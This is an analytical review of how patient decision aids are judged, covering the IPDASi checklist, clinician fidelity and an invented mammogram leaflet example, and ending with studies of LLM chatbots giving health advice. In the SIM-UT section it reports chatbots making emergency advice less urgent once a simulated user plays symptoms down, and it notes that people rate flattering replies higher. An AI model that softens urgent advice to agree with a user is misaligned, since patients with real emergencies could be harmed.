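Keeping an aid's content the same and changing how patients receive it is a better way to separate the aid's content from its use. Baptista and colleagues describe a 2003 trial by Frosch and others in which 226 men received the same material as either a video or a website. The video group had a set time to watch, while the website group could visit when they liked, and 39.5% of the website group never looked at any of it. The video group knew more afterwards. Men who went through the whole website did about as well as the video group, but they may have been more interested to begin with.

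The arithmetic is simple. If an aid raises knowledge by $g$ points among those who use it and does nothing for the rest, a trial in which a share $\pi$ of patients use it will measure

$$d=\pi g.$$

Suppose a thorough website adds 15 points for patients who read it, but only half do. The measured gain is then 7.5 points. If 80% of patients read a shorter leaflet that adds 10 points, the gain is 8, so the website could have a higher checklist score but a smaller measured gain. If use varies between trials for reasons unrelated to quality, it mainly adds noise to a regression on the score. But if thorough aids tend to score higher and discourage more patients from reading them, the regression could fail to show a real advantage in their content.

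An aid's content still matters when people read it. Pickles, Kazda and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating two decision aids for Australian men supporting informed decisions*, recruited about 3,000 men through an online panel and randomly assigned them to a full-length or abbreviated PSA aid. Slightly more men made an informed choice with the full-length aid (38%) than with the abbreviated one (33%; 95% confidence interval for the difference 1.1 to 8.2 percentage points).

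Conversation can also change what patients take from an aid. In *A decision aid versus shared decision making for prostate cancer screening*, Stamm, Banerji and colleagues (2017) randomized 329 patients of two doctors in Seattle to usual care, a printed aid, or the same aid with a scripted discussion. Out of seven true-or-false questions, the men answered 4.5 correctly with usual care or the aid alone, and 5.0 with the aid and the discussion. Men who had the discussion were also twice as likely as those given the aid alone to say they had talked about a possible procedure or surgery (33% against 16%). The aid's content was the same in both groups, so a content score could not have predicted these differences.

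This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The difference in knowledge was half a question, and the statistically significant result was for the discussion group compared with usual care (P = 0.042). No group had the discussion without the aid, so the doctors might have achieved the same result without the leaflet. The men were also highly educated, and the researchers wrote the knowledge test themselves and did not validate it.

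Stamm and colleagues report a more worrying result for men who had known their doctor for less than three years. Within a year, 41% of those given only the aid had a PSA test, compared with 8% of those in usual care. They suggest that men may rely more on an aid when they have less of a relationship with their doctor. That is plausible, but the 8% appears to be about two men out of 25, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

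When researchers measure an effect can matter as much as how patients use the aid. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* describes a German website on treatment that more than 26,000 men have used. A large randomized trial found no effect on the main outcomes after four weeks. But men who filled in the Decisional Conflict Scale immediately before and after using the website improved from 37.5 to 20.1. The before-and-after study had no control group and complete data for only 39% of users, so it probably overstates the benefit. Still, both results could be right if the website reduces decisional conflict immediately and men who don't use it catch up within a month.

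### Watching clinicians use an aid

None of these trials shows what a doctor does with an aid while the patient is in the room. Wyatt, Branda and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Peering into the black box*, using recordings from six randomized trials of aids designed by their group at the Mayo Clinic. The aids are short, and a clinician and patient go through them together. The decisions included whether to take a statin or an osteoporosis drug, which diabetes medicine to use, and what to do after a visit to the emergency department for chest pain. Of the 339 consultations in the groups with an aid, 229 had usable recordings.

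Wyatt and colleagues measured fidelity, meaning how closely clinicians followed the instructions for using the aid. The developers of each aid wrote a checklist of things the clinician should do, such as expressing the risk as a number of people out of 100, saying what period it covered, and showing it on the graph. A reviewer marked each item as present or absent, and the fidelity score was the percentage present.

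The average was 58%, and individual consultations ranged from 0% to 100%. In six of them the clinician did not use the aid at all. Wyatt and colleagues set the threshold for acceptable use at 66%, which they call somewhat arbitrary, and 47% of consultations reached it. Patients in those consultations did no better on the outcomes than the other patients. A later trial, *Making sense of diabetes medication decisions*, nevertheless set a similar threshold of more than 7 items out of 11.

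Clinicians asked about the patient's values and preferences in only 27% of consultations. The figure was 89% in one of the diabetes trials and zero in the trial for people who had had a heart attack. In that trial, three nurses not otherwise involved in the patients' care presented the aid, so the sessions were more like lessons than consultations. Fidelity did not reliably improve with practice. Among clinicians who used an aid more than once, it rose for 29% and fell for 31%.

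In 46% of the recorded consultations the clinician recommended an option, and in three quarters of those the patient had not asked for a recommendation. The reviewers thought that most of these unrequested recommendations reflected a leaning the clinician had already shown, although a recommendation can be a sensible response to what a patient has said. An aid can earn full marks for balance by giving both options equal detail, even if the clinician using it argues for one of them. Wyatt and colleagues left recommendations out of the fidelity score, so it did not measure this either.

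### What fidelity predicts

If how clinicians use an aid explains much of its effect, patients should do better when clinicians follow the instructions. Wyatt and colleagues compared fidelity, or how closely clinicians followed the instructions, with several outcomes. Observers used the OPTION scale to rate how far clinicians involved patients in the decision. Patients answered questions about the facts and completed parts of the Decisional Conflict Scale.

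Fidelity was associated with involvement (R² = 0.54, P < 0.0001) and less strongly with knowledge (R² = 0.095, P = 0.011), but not with decisional conflict (R² = 0.02, P = 0.845). R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for, so fidelity seems to explain more than half of the variation in involvement.

It almost certainly explains much less. The model was stratified by trial, so its R² can include differences between the trials themselves, such as generally higher involvement in one clinic than in another. The P values give a rough idea of what fidelity contributes. If $t$ is the test statistic behind a P value and $df$ is the degrees of freedom, here around 200, a single predictor's share of the variation is about

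$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+df}.$$

| Outcome | Reported R² | Share that the P value implies for fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Patient involvement | 54% | at least 7% |
| Knowledge | 9.5% | about 3% |
| Decisional conflict | 2.3% | close to 0% |

The problem is clearest for decisional conflict. If fidelity alone accounted for 2.3% of the variation among 229 patients, the P value would be about 0.02, far from the reported 0.845. For involvement, the P value gives only a lower limit on the variation explained, but results from single trials also suggest that fidelity explains less than 54%. The correlation was 0.28 in the chest pain trial and 0.56 in one of the diabetes trials, or about 8% and 31% of the variation. It was not significant in the other three sets of recordings, though these were small, with 23 to 49 consultations each.

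Part of the link with involvement comes from measuring the same behaviour twice. Wyatt and colleagues point out that both the fidelity checklists and the OPTION scale give credit for presenting more than one option and explaining the pros and cons. The link with knowledge does not have this overlap, since patients answered the knowledge questions themselves. But fidelity was not associated with whether patients knew their own risk (P = 0.861), even though several checklist items cover explaining risk in numbers and pictures.

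Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to follow the instructions well or badly, so those who followed them well may be better at explaining things, and curious patients may benefit more from seeing any clinician. Randomly assigning the aid itself gives stronger evidence that it can change a consultation. In *Shared decision making for patients with type 2 diabetes*, clinicians with an aid covered 66% of the checklist items, while those without one covered 20%. The clinicians with an aid also had OPTION scores 21.4 points higher out of 100 (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 36.3), though only 39 consultations were recorded.

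Studies of other aids found similar differences but controlled less for other causes. In *Shared decision making and antibiotic benefit-harm conversations*, general practitioners averaged 38.8 on the OPTION scale in 15 consultations with an aid and 22.7 in 21 without one, but they may have used the aids when they had more time or a more interested patient. *Visual decision aids to support communication and shared decision-making* reports that kidney specialists involved patients more than clinicians treating osteoarthritis did, but their consultations were also longer, averaging 42 minutes compared with 12.

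Wyatt and colleagues suggest two interpretations of their results. Clinicians may have used the aids too poorly to get the full benefit, in which case the trials underestimate what the aids can do. Or the developers may have been wrong about which steps matter. All the trials concluded that the aids worked even though average fidelity was only 58%, so some of the steps may be unnecessary. Like IPDASi, then, the fidelity checklists don't show which items help patients.

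### A score for the document

An IPDASi score rates only the document, but an aid's effect in a trial also depends on who used it and in what setting, so the effect can change when the document does not. The Seattle leaflet had no measurable effect on knowledge by itself, and men learned less from Frosch's material when they had to find the time to look at it. A high score could still be a useful guide to what an aid can achieve when people use it properly, even if it doesn't predict what the aid will achieve in a given clinic.

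Defenders of IPDASi can fairly reply that it was not designed to rate the consultation, and that raters cannot know what a doctor will say with the aid at hand. But this does little to help a hospital choose an aid that will work for its patients. According to Baptista and colleagues, the IPDAS Collaboration's original background paper counts discussing preferences with a practitioner and being involved in the decision among the signs that an aid is effective. Whether the checklist should be expected to predict such results depends on its purpose, which researchers dispute.

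Future trials could make the score easier to test by reporting how many patients opened the aid, how much of it they read and whether a clinician went through it with them. Websites can record the first two automatically. A meta-regression could then include use as well as baseline knowledge, so that a high-scoring aid would not count against the score just because patients never opened it.

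## Rescoring breast screening aids, and the dispute over what the checklist is for

*Quality of decision aids developed for women at average risk* (Hild, Johanet and colleagues, 2020) used the 47-item version of IPDASi to score 23 aids for women deciding whether to have mammograms. According to CancerNetwork, a news site for cancer specialists, Hild and colleagues suggested that new aids should be evaluated with IPDASi before they are published. Three researchers who object to using a single instrument this way then used the same ratings to show how much the results depend on which items are counted.

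### Five items instead of forty-seven

Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput (2020), in *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted*, kept only five items:

- The aid lets patients compare the good and bad features of the options.
- It gives the probabilities of the outcomes.
- It asks patients which features matter most to them.
- The aid or its documentation describes how the makers selected or combined the research evidence.
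- The makers field-tested the aid with patients who were facing the decision.

Version 4.0 puts all five in its quality group, so an aid can be certified without meeting any of them. Dowie and colleagues argue that an aid must meet five of the ten certification criteria to count as a decision aid at all. They consider the other five, including the four about tests, redundant because an aid that gave outcome probabilities properly would already cover them.

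Scores on the five items had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on all 47, but only 0.66 with scores on the certification criteria. If a pass means at least a 3 on every one of the five, three of the 23 aids pass. Two aids, which Dowie and colleagues call Schonberg and Keevil, trade places:

| Aid | IPDASi certification criteria | The five items |
|---|---|---|
| Schonberg | Fails: no update policy, no next steps after a negative result | Passes |
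| Keevil | Passes | Fails: too little on how the makers selected the evidence |

The paper doesn't give ranks, but its correlations imply that the order of the aids changes a fair amount from one list to another. If scores follow a bell curve, two lists with a correlation of 0.89 put about 15% of all pairs of aids in opposite orders, and two lists with a correlation of 0.66 do so for about 27%. With 23 aids, and therefore 253 pairs, that is roughly 38 and 68 disagreements about which aid is better. The 0.89 correlation is high partly because the five items are among the 47.

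Nobody compared either ranking with what women learned or chose, so the rescoring can't establish which list identifies the better aids. It shows that a committee's choice of checklist items could change which aid a hospital buys.

One of the objections is about arithmetic. IPDASi asks for the chances of true and false results from a test, and Dowie and colleagues think these mislead people who don't also know how common the disease is. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, the mammogram detects 5 of them, and it wrongly flags 7% of the women without cancer. A reader might take the 7% to mean that a positive result is nearly always right. The share of positive results that are wrong is

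$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f+ps}=\frac{0.994\times0.07}{0.994\times0.07+0.006\times0.83}\approx 0.93,$$

where $p$ is the share of women with cancer, $f$ the false positive rate and $s$ the share of cancers that the test detects. About 70 women get a false alarm for every 5 whose cancer the test finds. An aid could state both rates correctly, earn full marks for them and leave most readers with the wrong idea.

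Dowie and colleagues also object to judging an aid by how its makers developed it if its results have been properly tested. That objection fits poorly with two of their own five items, which are about field testing and the selection of evidence. They would prefer to drop such lists and measure each tool in use, as they explain in a companion paper on outcome measures. The five items are best read as showing that other defensible choices give different results.

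### An index made of its parts

A nurse who takes a patient's temperature with three thermometers has three readings of one thing. If she puts one thermometer away she loses some precision, but the other two still measure temperature. A cost-of-living index works differently. A statistician who takes rent out of it has changed what "cost of living" means. The thermometers are reflective measures and the index is a formative one:

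$$\text{reflective: } x_k=\lambda_k T+e_k \qquad\qquad \text{formative: } S=\sum_k w_k x_k$$

In the first equation, a true value $T$ produces each reading $x_k$, apart from an error $e_k$. In the second, the total $S$ has no meaning until someone chooses the items $x_k$ and their weights $w_k$.

IPDASi is formative, meaning that its items, such as naming the aid's funder and asking about patients' values, together define quality rather than being caused by it. Dowie and colleagues infer that no total is the true quality of an aid, and that a rival index measures a different thing under the same name. IPDASi's equal weighting of dimensions is one choice among many, and Dowie and colleagues published a spreadsheet in which readers can weight the 47 items as they like.

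Dowie and colleagues also argue that such choices nearly always suit the interests of the people who make them, including money, career, reputation and loyalty to a theory. For example, IPDASi gives no credit for calculating which option best fits a patient's values, and they think this spares clinicians from patients who arrive with a calculated opinion. They openly favour tools that do this calculation, so their own list is no more neutral. The claim about motives is hard to test and adds little to their argument, since an item can be useful to patients whoever else it suits.

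The point about formative indexes is sound, but it has less force against prediction than against talk of "quality". A hospital that wants its patients to know the risks of surgery has named an outcome, and trials can then show which index forecasts that outcome better. The correlation of 0.89 between the two lists does not settle the matter in advance. If the 47-item score had a correlation of 0.30 with trial effects, the correlation for the five-item score could lie anywhere in the range

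$$0.89\times0.30\pm\sqrt{(1-0.89^2)(1-0.30^2)},$$

which runs from −0.17 to 0.70. Two scores can agree closely about which aids are good while only one of them predicts anything.

Dowie and colleagues would answer that the choice of outcome reflects someone's preferences too. Their example is the Decisional Conflict Scale. On three of its items, patients rate whether the decision feels easy, whether they are sure what to choose, and whether the best choice is clear. An aid that accurately reports a near tie between two treatments may leave patients unsure, and it will then score worse than one that makes the choice look simpler than it is. In 20 trials from the Cochrane review, patients with an aid scored 46% higher on these uncertainty items than on the other four parts of the scale. That figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for patients without an aid, who may also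 score higher on these items. But the scale still has this flaw, which gives researchers a reason to trust other outcomes more.

Dowie and colleagues would also leave out knowledge tests, later regret and the match between values and choice, and judge a tool by the quality of the opinion it helps a patient form at the time. Few people would go that far. A patient who does not know that an operation can cause incontinence has not formed a good opinion about it, however well the tool combined her answers.

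### Expert opinion and active ingredients

Hilary Bekker, who studies medical decision making at the University of Leeds, had criticized reliance on the checklist ten years earlier in *The loss of reason in patient decision aid research* (2010). Bekker notes that the criteria came largely from expert opinion. Researchers also disagree about which parts of a decision aid change how people decide. A developer who follows the list uncritically may therefore include parts that do nothing and miss parts that matter, so following the list is not enough to produce good decisions.

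The claim about expert opinion was largely true of the 2006 checklist, although Elwyn and colleagues found that voters favoured criteria with evidence behind them. The claim about active ingredients still holds for most of the list, because trials of single components support only a few items. Bekker's modest conclusion, that meeting the criteria does not guarantee a good decision, follows easily, and even a committed defender of IPDAS could accept it.

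Bekker's subtitle asks whether checklists damage decision aids. They might if a team with a small budget spent its time on update policies and author credentials instead of testing its wording on patients. No study described so far has measured this. Bekker has also worked on the standards. The IPDAS Collaboration listed Bekker on its criteria panels in 2005, and Volk and colleagues list Bekker as a co-author of version 5.0.

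Cathy Charles and Amiram Gafni, health researchers at McMaster University in Canada, and their colleagues (2005) proposed a requirement more basic than trial evidence. Anyone who sets a goal for decision aids should explain why it matters, define it well enough to measure, and say how a given feature of an aid would achieve it. They also wanted patients to be told about the value assumptions built into an aid. For instance, a rating exercise is based on the assumption that people decide better when they consider each feature separately, and some patients may disagree.

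McDonald, Charles and Gafni (2014), in *Assessing the conceptual clarity and evidence base of quality criteria/standards*, applied this kind of test to the checklist's probability criteria. They found that some central concepts were undefined and that both the evidence and the theory had gaps. For example, the background report that voters could consult in 2005 aimed for patients to understand the chances of benefit and harm, but it did not say what counts as understanding. Its main evidence came from trials in which more patients gave realistic figures after using an aid. A woman may repeat "3 in 1,000" correctly without knowing whether that is a lot or whether it applies to her. Accurate risk perception, the outcome in the regression on probability scores, has the same problem, since a correct answer may show memory more than understanding.

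The theoretical support in the background report was also weak. It cited expected utility theory, prospect theory and research on how feelings shape the response to risk. These are rival accounts of how people choose under uncertainty, and none of them explains why a common denominator would help a patient understand the figures. These weaknesses in the collaboration's 2005 justification don't show that the criteria are wrong, and later experiments have supported several of the formats.

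The most demanding critic is Sheridan (2022), in *Translating Evidence Updates to International Standards*. In 2021, the collaboration published 13 evidence reviews, and Stacey and Volk wrote in their introduction that evidence continued to support the minimal criteria. Sheridan found that many of these reviews examined what developers usually do or what experts believe is best, when they should have examined what works best. Sheridan would make a criterion compulsory only if there was at least moderate certainty that it did substantially more good than harm, and warns that standards based on weaker evidence could make aids worse. Sheridan also thinks that, with some ingenuity, randomized trials could test any of the processes and components involved.

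### Reasons for standards that do not depend on prediction

Sheridan's rule would remove the requirement to name the funder unless a trial showed that naming it helps patients. Many people would find that strange. A patient reading about a drug is entitled to know that its manufacturer paid for the leaflet, even if the information changes neither her knowledge score nor her choice. A developer who hides this wrongs her, whether or not checklist scores predict outcomes. The requirement is also still needed, because 24% of the 51 aids in *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* did not meet the criterion on funding, and 33% did not meet the one on update policy.

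Standards are also meant to protect patients from harm, and the policy brief by Stacey and colleagues puts this reason first. A rule can prevent harm even if compliance with it doesn't predict how well aids work on average. Suppose one aid in fifty comes from a company that exaggerates the benefit of its own drug. Keeping that aid out of clinics could spare thousands of patients a bad choice, but a single aid would barely affect a regression across fifty trials.

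A common checklist also makes aids easier to compare. Without one, a hospital with four leaflets on the same operation has to work out for itself which give probabilities, which cite their evidence and which are ten years old. Ratings on the separate items show this, and they remain useful even if the total score doesn't predict how well an aid works.

The collaboration does change its criteria. The organisers based the proposals for version 5.0 on the 2024 Cochrane review and the 2021 evidence reviews. The new list gives credit for an explicit values exercise, which IPDASi did not, and for diagrams that show the whole group as well as the people affected. The collaboration now generally prefers numbers to words. The list no longer gives credit for letting patients choose how to view the probabilities, and voters rejected three proposals, including one for an expiry date. These changes make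 it harder to dismiss the standard as a committee's fixed opinion, although proposals still needed enough votes to be included.

The defence is strongest for disclosure, because the duty to be honest with patients does not depend on trial results. Defending the checklist as protection from harm requires more evidence. For example, a vote on how risky it would be to leave out an update policy cannot establish whether leaving it out misleads anyone.

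The defence also does not cover everything the collaboration hopes the standards will do. Stacey and Volk describe the collaboration's aim as improving the effectiveness of decision aids as well as their quality. The policy brief invites policy makers and patients to use the criteria to determine whether an aid is of high quality, which most people would take to mean that it works well. Protection and honesty may be enough to justify the essential criteria. But many of the 54 enhancing criteria are supposed to make aids better, so it is fair to ask whether aids that meet more of them help patients more.

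### A balanced leaflet that misleads

Protection also depends on whether the checklist items catch aids that would do harm. A hypothetical breast clinic leaflet, "A mammogram every year or every two years?", shows one benefit and one harm in the same font, both as numbers out of 1,000 women over ten years. The table gives these figures and others that the clinic left out, all of them invented.

| Out of 1,000 women over ten years | Every year | Every two years | No mammograms (left out) |
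|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors find breast cancer | 34 | 31 | 25 |
| False alarm and further tests | 400 | 250 | 0 |
| Death from breast cancer (left out) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Treatment for a cancer that would never have caused trouble (left out) | 9 | 6 | 0 |

According to the leaflet, yearly mammograms find three more cancers and cause 150 more false alarms. The three extra cancers would never have caused trouble, and the same number of women die whether or not screening is yearly. But a woman who reads the leaflet may well accept the false alarms because she thinks the extra cancers could have killed someone. The leaflet therefore presents a harm as the advantage of yearly screening. It also leaves out the option of declining mammograms altogether, which on these figures means one more death per 1,000 women and at least six fewer unnecessary treatments.

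Every number in the leaflet is correct, and the leaflet passes the item on equal detail. Other items do better:

| What the IPDASi item covers | Does it catch the leaflet? |
|---|---|
| Equal detail for good and bad features | No |
| Comparison of the options' features | No |
| Event rates for a defined group over the same period | No |
| The available options | Only if the rater questions how the clinic framed the decision |
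| What happens if the patient does nothing | Yes |
| Chances of finding the disease with and without screening | Yes |
| Detection of disease that would never have caused problems | Yes |

No item asks specifically for deaths from breast cancer, so the leaflet could lack that row and lose nothing for it.

The total score would hardly reflect the problem. If a strict rater gave the leaflet the lowest grade on the last four items in the table and the highest on everything else, it would still score 95.3 out of 100 under the standard weighting. The pass marks work much better, because the item on harmless disease is a certification criterion in version 4.0 and an essential one in version 5.0, and the leaflet would fail under both. That item is worth having because real aids often omit the subject. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, a review of trials, found that fewer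 than a quarter of the aids met it.

The example also counts against the shorter list. Dowie and colleagues call the item on harmless disease redundant because a proper account of the outcome probabilities would include it. A proper account would, but a rater who looks for outcome probabilities will find them in this leaflet and may give it full marks despite the omission. A separate item on harmless disease makes it harder for developers to leave out an outcome they tend to forget.

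The checklist gives less protection against omitted outcomes in aids about treatment, because its items on tests do not apply to them. A leaflet on knee surgery could report pain after three months, when surgery looks better than physiotherapy, and omit pain after two years, when the two give the same results. No item would identify the missing figure. The balance criterion in version 5.0 is an improvement because it covers completeness, but a rater can judge completeness only if she already knows which outcomes the leaflet should include.

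A later IPDAS background chapter recommends that developers ask patients what they need to know, because patients' needs often differ from their clinicians' priorities. Among the screening aids reviewed in the background document for the original IPDAS vote, ten developers had explained how they chose their content, and only five of them had consulted patients.

Asking readers whether an aid is balanced is less useful for finding omissions, because people seldom notice that an option is missing if they have never heard of it. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013) includes a study of men with prostate cancer who were choosing between surgery and radiotherapy. Of the 153 who answered, 147 called the information balanced. The other possible answers were that it favoured surgery or one of two kinds of radiotherapy,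 so a man who thought something was missing had no way to say so.

A randomized trial might not reveal the problem with the mammogram leaflet either. If the researchers took their knowledge questions from its text, women who had read it would do well. They would probably also feel sure of their decision, because the choice looks simple. A woman who cares most about surviving cancer would choose yearly mammograms, and the researchers would record that her choice matched her values. The leaflet would then have a high checklist score and a good trial result, and in a regression it would count as evidence that the checklist predicts how well aids work. To find the problem, researchers would have to ask about facts the leaflet omits, such as how many women die with and without screening. These questions test balanced understanding, which means knowing the main benefits and harms of every option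 and roughly how large they are.

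## A chatbot trial: good answers and what users understood

As with the mammogram leaflet, experts can find a chatbot's answer accurate while the person who asked comes away with the wrong idea. Millions of people now ask chatbots health questions. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that write text in reply to a message. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Oxford that found a wide gap between how good the models' answers were and how well people did with them.

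### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to imagine having a medical problem at home. Working with a group of doctors, the researchers had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Participants had to say which condition might explain the symptoms and what to do about it, such as treating it themselves, seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked, such as a search engine.

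Published accounts differ on how many scenarios each person saw. The German technology site heise gives one in *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, while the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), gives ten. Neither figure fits the public dataset, which contains 1,800 conversations according to *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026). If the four groups were about the same size, about 970 people used a chatbot, averaging about two conversations each.

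| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| People with their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were significantly less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. All the groups did about equally well at choosing care. The models themselves were not very good at choosing care, so people who simply followed a model's advice would have gained only about 13 percentage points over the control group.

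Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the figures for the models "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the queries. Her objection is fair, since it is easier for a model to answer well when one message contains every relevant detail than when a user mentions a headache but leaves out when it started. The 94.9% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit than as the performance a member of the public should expect. But the objection does not affect the more worrying comparison, between people with a chatbot and people without one.

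It also contrasts with trials of decision aids, where patients with an aid nearly always learn more than patients in usual care. This may be partly because the tasks differ. A knowledge test can cover facts printed in the aid, whereas the Oxford participants had to apply what they read to a particular case. An aid also gives every reader the same prepared text, while a chatbot's answer depends on what the reader thinks to type.

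### Where the information was lost

Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) explain in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that participants often did not know what information the model needed. When the researchers read 30 conversations closely, they often found incomplete or incorrect descriptions from participants, and sometimes misleading or incorrect replies from the model.

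Small differences in wording also changed the answers a great deal, for instance when a participant mentioned a trip to Saudi Arabia or said that a headache had come on "suddenly". Some of this sensitivity is medically appropriate, since a sudden, severe headache can be a sign of bleeding on the brain. But a person without medical training may not know to mention that a headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would ask about.

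The models still named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations. Compared with the 94.9% they reached with the full scenario, that is a loss of 22 to 30 points. A further loss of at least 30 points came afterwards, between the conversation and the participant's own answer. Let $m$ be the share of conversations in which the model names a relevant condition, $a$ the share of those users who then give one as their answer, and $b$ the share of the remaining users who get there by themselves. The share of users who answer correctly is

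$$u = ma + (1-m)b.$$

From the published figures, $a$ is at most 0.53, taking $u$ as 0.345, $m$ as 0.65 and $b$ as zero. So at best about half of the people whose chatbot named a relevant condition then named one themselves. In the control group, 47% named one without a chatbot.

Users passed over answers that were on their screens partly because the replies often mixed good suggestions with poor ones, which they had trouble telling apart. A GP on the research team adds, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that participants did not always notice the relevant condition or remember it when they wrote down their answer. Checking only whether the right diagnosis appears in the text would miss these problems.

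The formula also gives a rough idea of what a model could achieve through better medical knowledge alone. If it named a relevant condition in every conversation and people took up its suggestions at the same rate, at most 53% of them would answer correctly, only slightly more than in the control group. A newer model might also ask better questions or make fewer suggestions, which would raise $a$.

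An earlier German experiment tested only how people respond to the advice they read. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker. The researchers had entered the whole description into ChatGPT themselves, so participants could not leave out any details.

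ChatGPT's advice made no difference, with 54.8% of choices correct before and 54.2% after. Ada's advice raised the figure from 53.2% to 64.5%, so people can evidently use good advice from a machine. Ada had got 19 of the 27 cases (70%) right in an earlier study, which means its users achieved about two thirds of the gain they would have made by always following it.

ChatGPT's result has two possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. One is that its advice was hard to use. In interviews with 24 other people, who did use the systems themselves, some felt overwhelmed by too much information. The other is that its advice was hardly better than the participants' own judgement. In a review of such tests, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, language models alone chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases and laypeople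 in 47% to 62%, so a middling model would have added little.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers commonly test language models' medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Bean and colleagues compared MedQA scores with real users' results in 30 cases, presumably three models on ten scenarios. In 26 cases the model's MedQA score was higher than the users' score, and MedQA scores above 80% sometimes accompanied user scores below 20%.

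This shows that an exam score is not an estimate of how often users will be right. It is weaker evidence about whether the score has predictive validity, because a benchmark could greatly overestimate users' results with every model and still rank the models correctly. Bean and colleagues report that none of the benchmarks they tried could predict when people's conversations with a model would fail. But a developer choosing between models needs to know how well benchmarks rank them, and the trial included only three. With three models, a correlation between exam scores and user results has to reach 0.997 to be statistically significant. Whether exam scores rank models correctly therefore remains about as uncertain as the value of the probabilities score was after sixteen trials.

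Simulated users are the other cheap substitute for testing with real people. A researcher tells one language model to play a patient with certain symptoms and talk to the chatbot under test. These simulations did not predict the failures with real people either. Researchers still use them, partly because recruiting a thousand people is slow and some tests would be unethical with real patients.

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) used simulated patients to evaluate an AI decision aid about antidepressants. Its developers checked whether the simulated patients stuck to their assigned medical histories, and a language model judged 96.6% of 8,210 medical details accurate. This check is useful, but it only measures how closely the simulated patients followed their files. A real patient may forget a drug she takes or think it is not worth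 mentioning, so a simulated patient that reproduces the file faithfully will be too helpful in this respect. Some simulated patients had deliberately altered details, and in those cases human annotators agreed with each other much less (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.73 overall).

Simulations are better suited to finding faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) ran more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages with chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma. The chatbots at first correctly recognized emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy. But when the simulated user then played the symptom down, for instance by calling it a tiny amount, they tended to make their advice less urgent. One such conversation is enough to show that the fault exists, but estimating how often it would harm real patients requires a study with real patients.

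Users' own ratings are not a safe substitute for testing what they understood. *SIM-UT* cites research in which people rated flattering replies as better and more trustworthy, so a woman who has just told herself that the bleeding is nothing may well be grateful to a chatbot that agrees. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that asks for context before it answers, which addresses one weakness of the Oxford conversations, the missing details. In a randomized, blinded study, people found it more helpful and more relevant than an ordinary chatbot, but those ratings don't show whether they also understood more.

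Researchers could run a better test with the Oxford conversations. Two raters in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* scored the longest conversations from two of the scenarios for how well the model communicated, without knowing how the participants had done. They sometimes disagreed. When a model failed to respond, one rater took it for a technical fault and the other called it "hostile". With clearer instructions, raters could score many more of the 1,800 conversations, and researchers could check whether people did better after the higher-scoring ones. This study would have far more data than the regression on sixteen decision aids, but it would share one of the regression's weaknesses, because people who describe their symptoms well will get better conversations and might have done better anyway.

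### Newer models and trials with patients

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six newer models chose the right level of care in 81.8% of attempts at 60 written cases. These cases differ from the Oxford ones, so the difference between 56.3% and 81.8% is not a reliable measure of progress. When the models answered in free text, they were right on 84.7% of cases that included objective data but only 72.6% of those that described symptoms alone, which are usually all a person at home can describe.

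Another test without users gave a more alarming result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that the health service OpenAI launched in January 2026 rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. The GP writing for Gavi takes studies of newer systems as a sign that the same problems remain, which may be true. But a test of the model alone can show only that some answers are still wrong, not whether people now benefit more from the right ones.

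A large Chinese trial may help to answer that. Its listing on Syfrah (2025), a site that copies trial registrations, describes 6,360 laypeople who each read one of 48 short cases, gave a first opinion, and then answered again after using either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial ended in July 2025, and its results do not seem to be out yet. The researchers planned to exclude people who finished in under three minutes with the search engine or under six minutes with the chatbot. Chatting may take longer, but if the stricter limit removes more of the careless participants from the chatbot group, the chatbot will look better than it is.

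No randomized trial with a model from 2026 seems to have reported what users understood or chose, so nobody yet knows whether the gap has narrowed. It could have widened if the models now give better answers when tested alone but people still take in only half of what they read.

The trials with patients are small or measure something else. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients* (Hwang, 2026) describes a Korean pilot trial with dialysis patients. Fifteen clinical experts rated four models' answers to 60 patient questions, and the team built two chatbots on GPT-4o, the model with the highest ratings. Both chatbots looked up passages in the same medical library before replying, but only one also used the patient's clinical data. After four weeks, patients with the tailored chatbot reported less need for information about their diet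 and medicines than patients with the general one (2.93 against 3.86 on a five-point scale).

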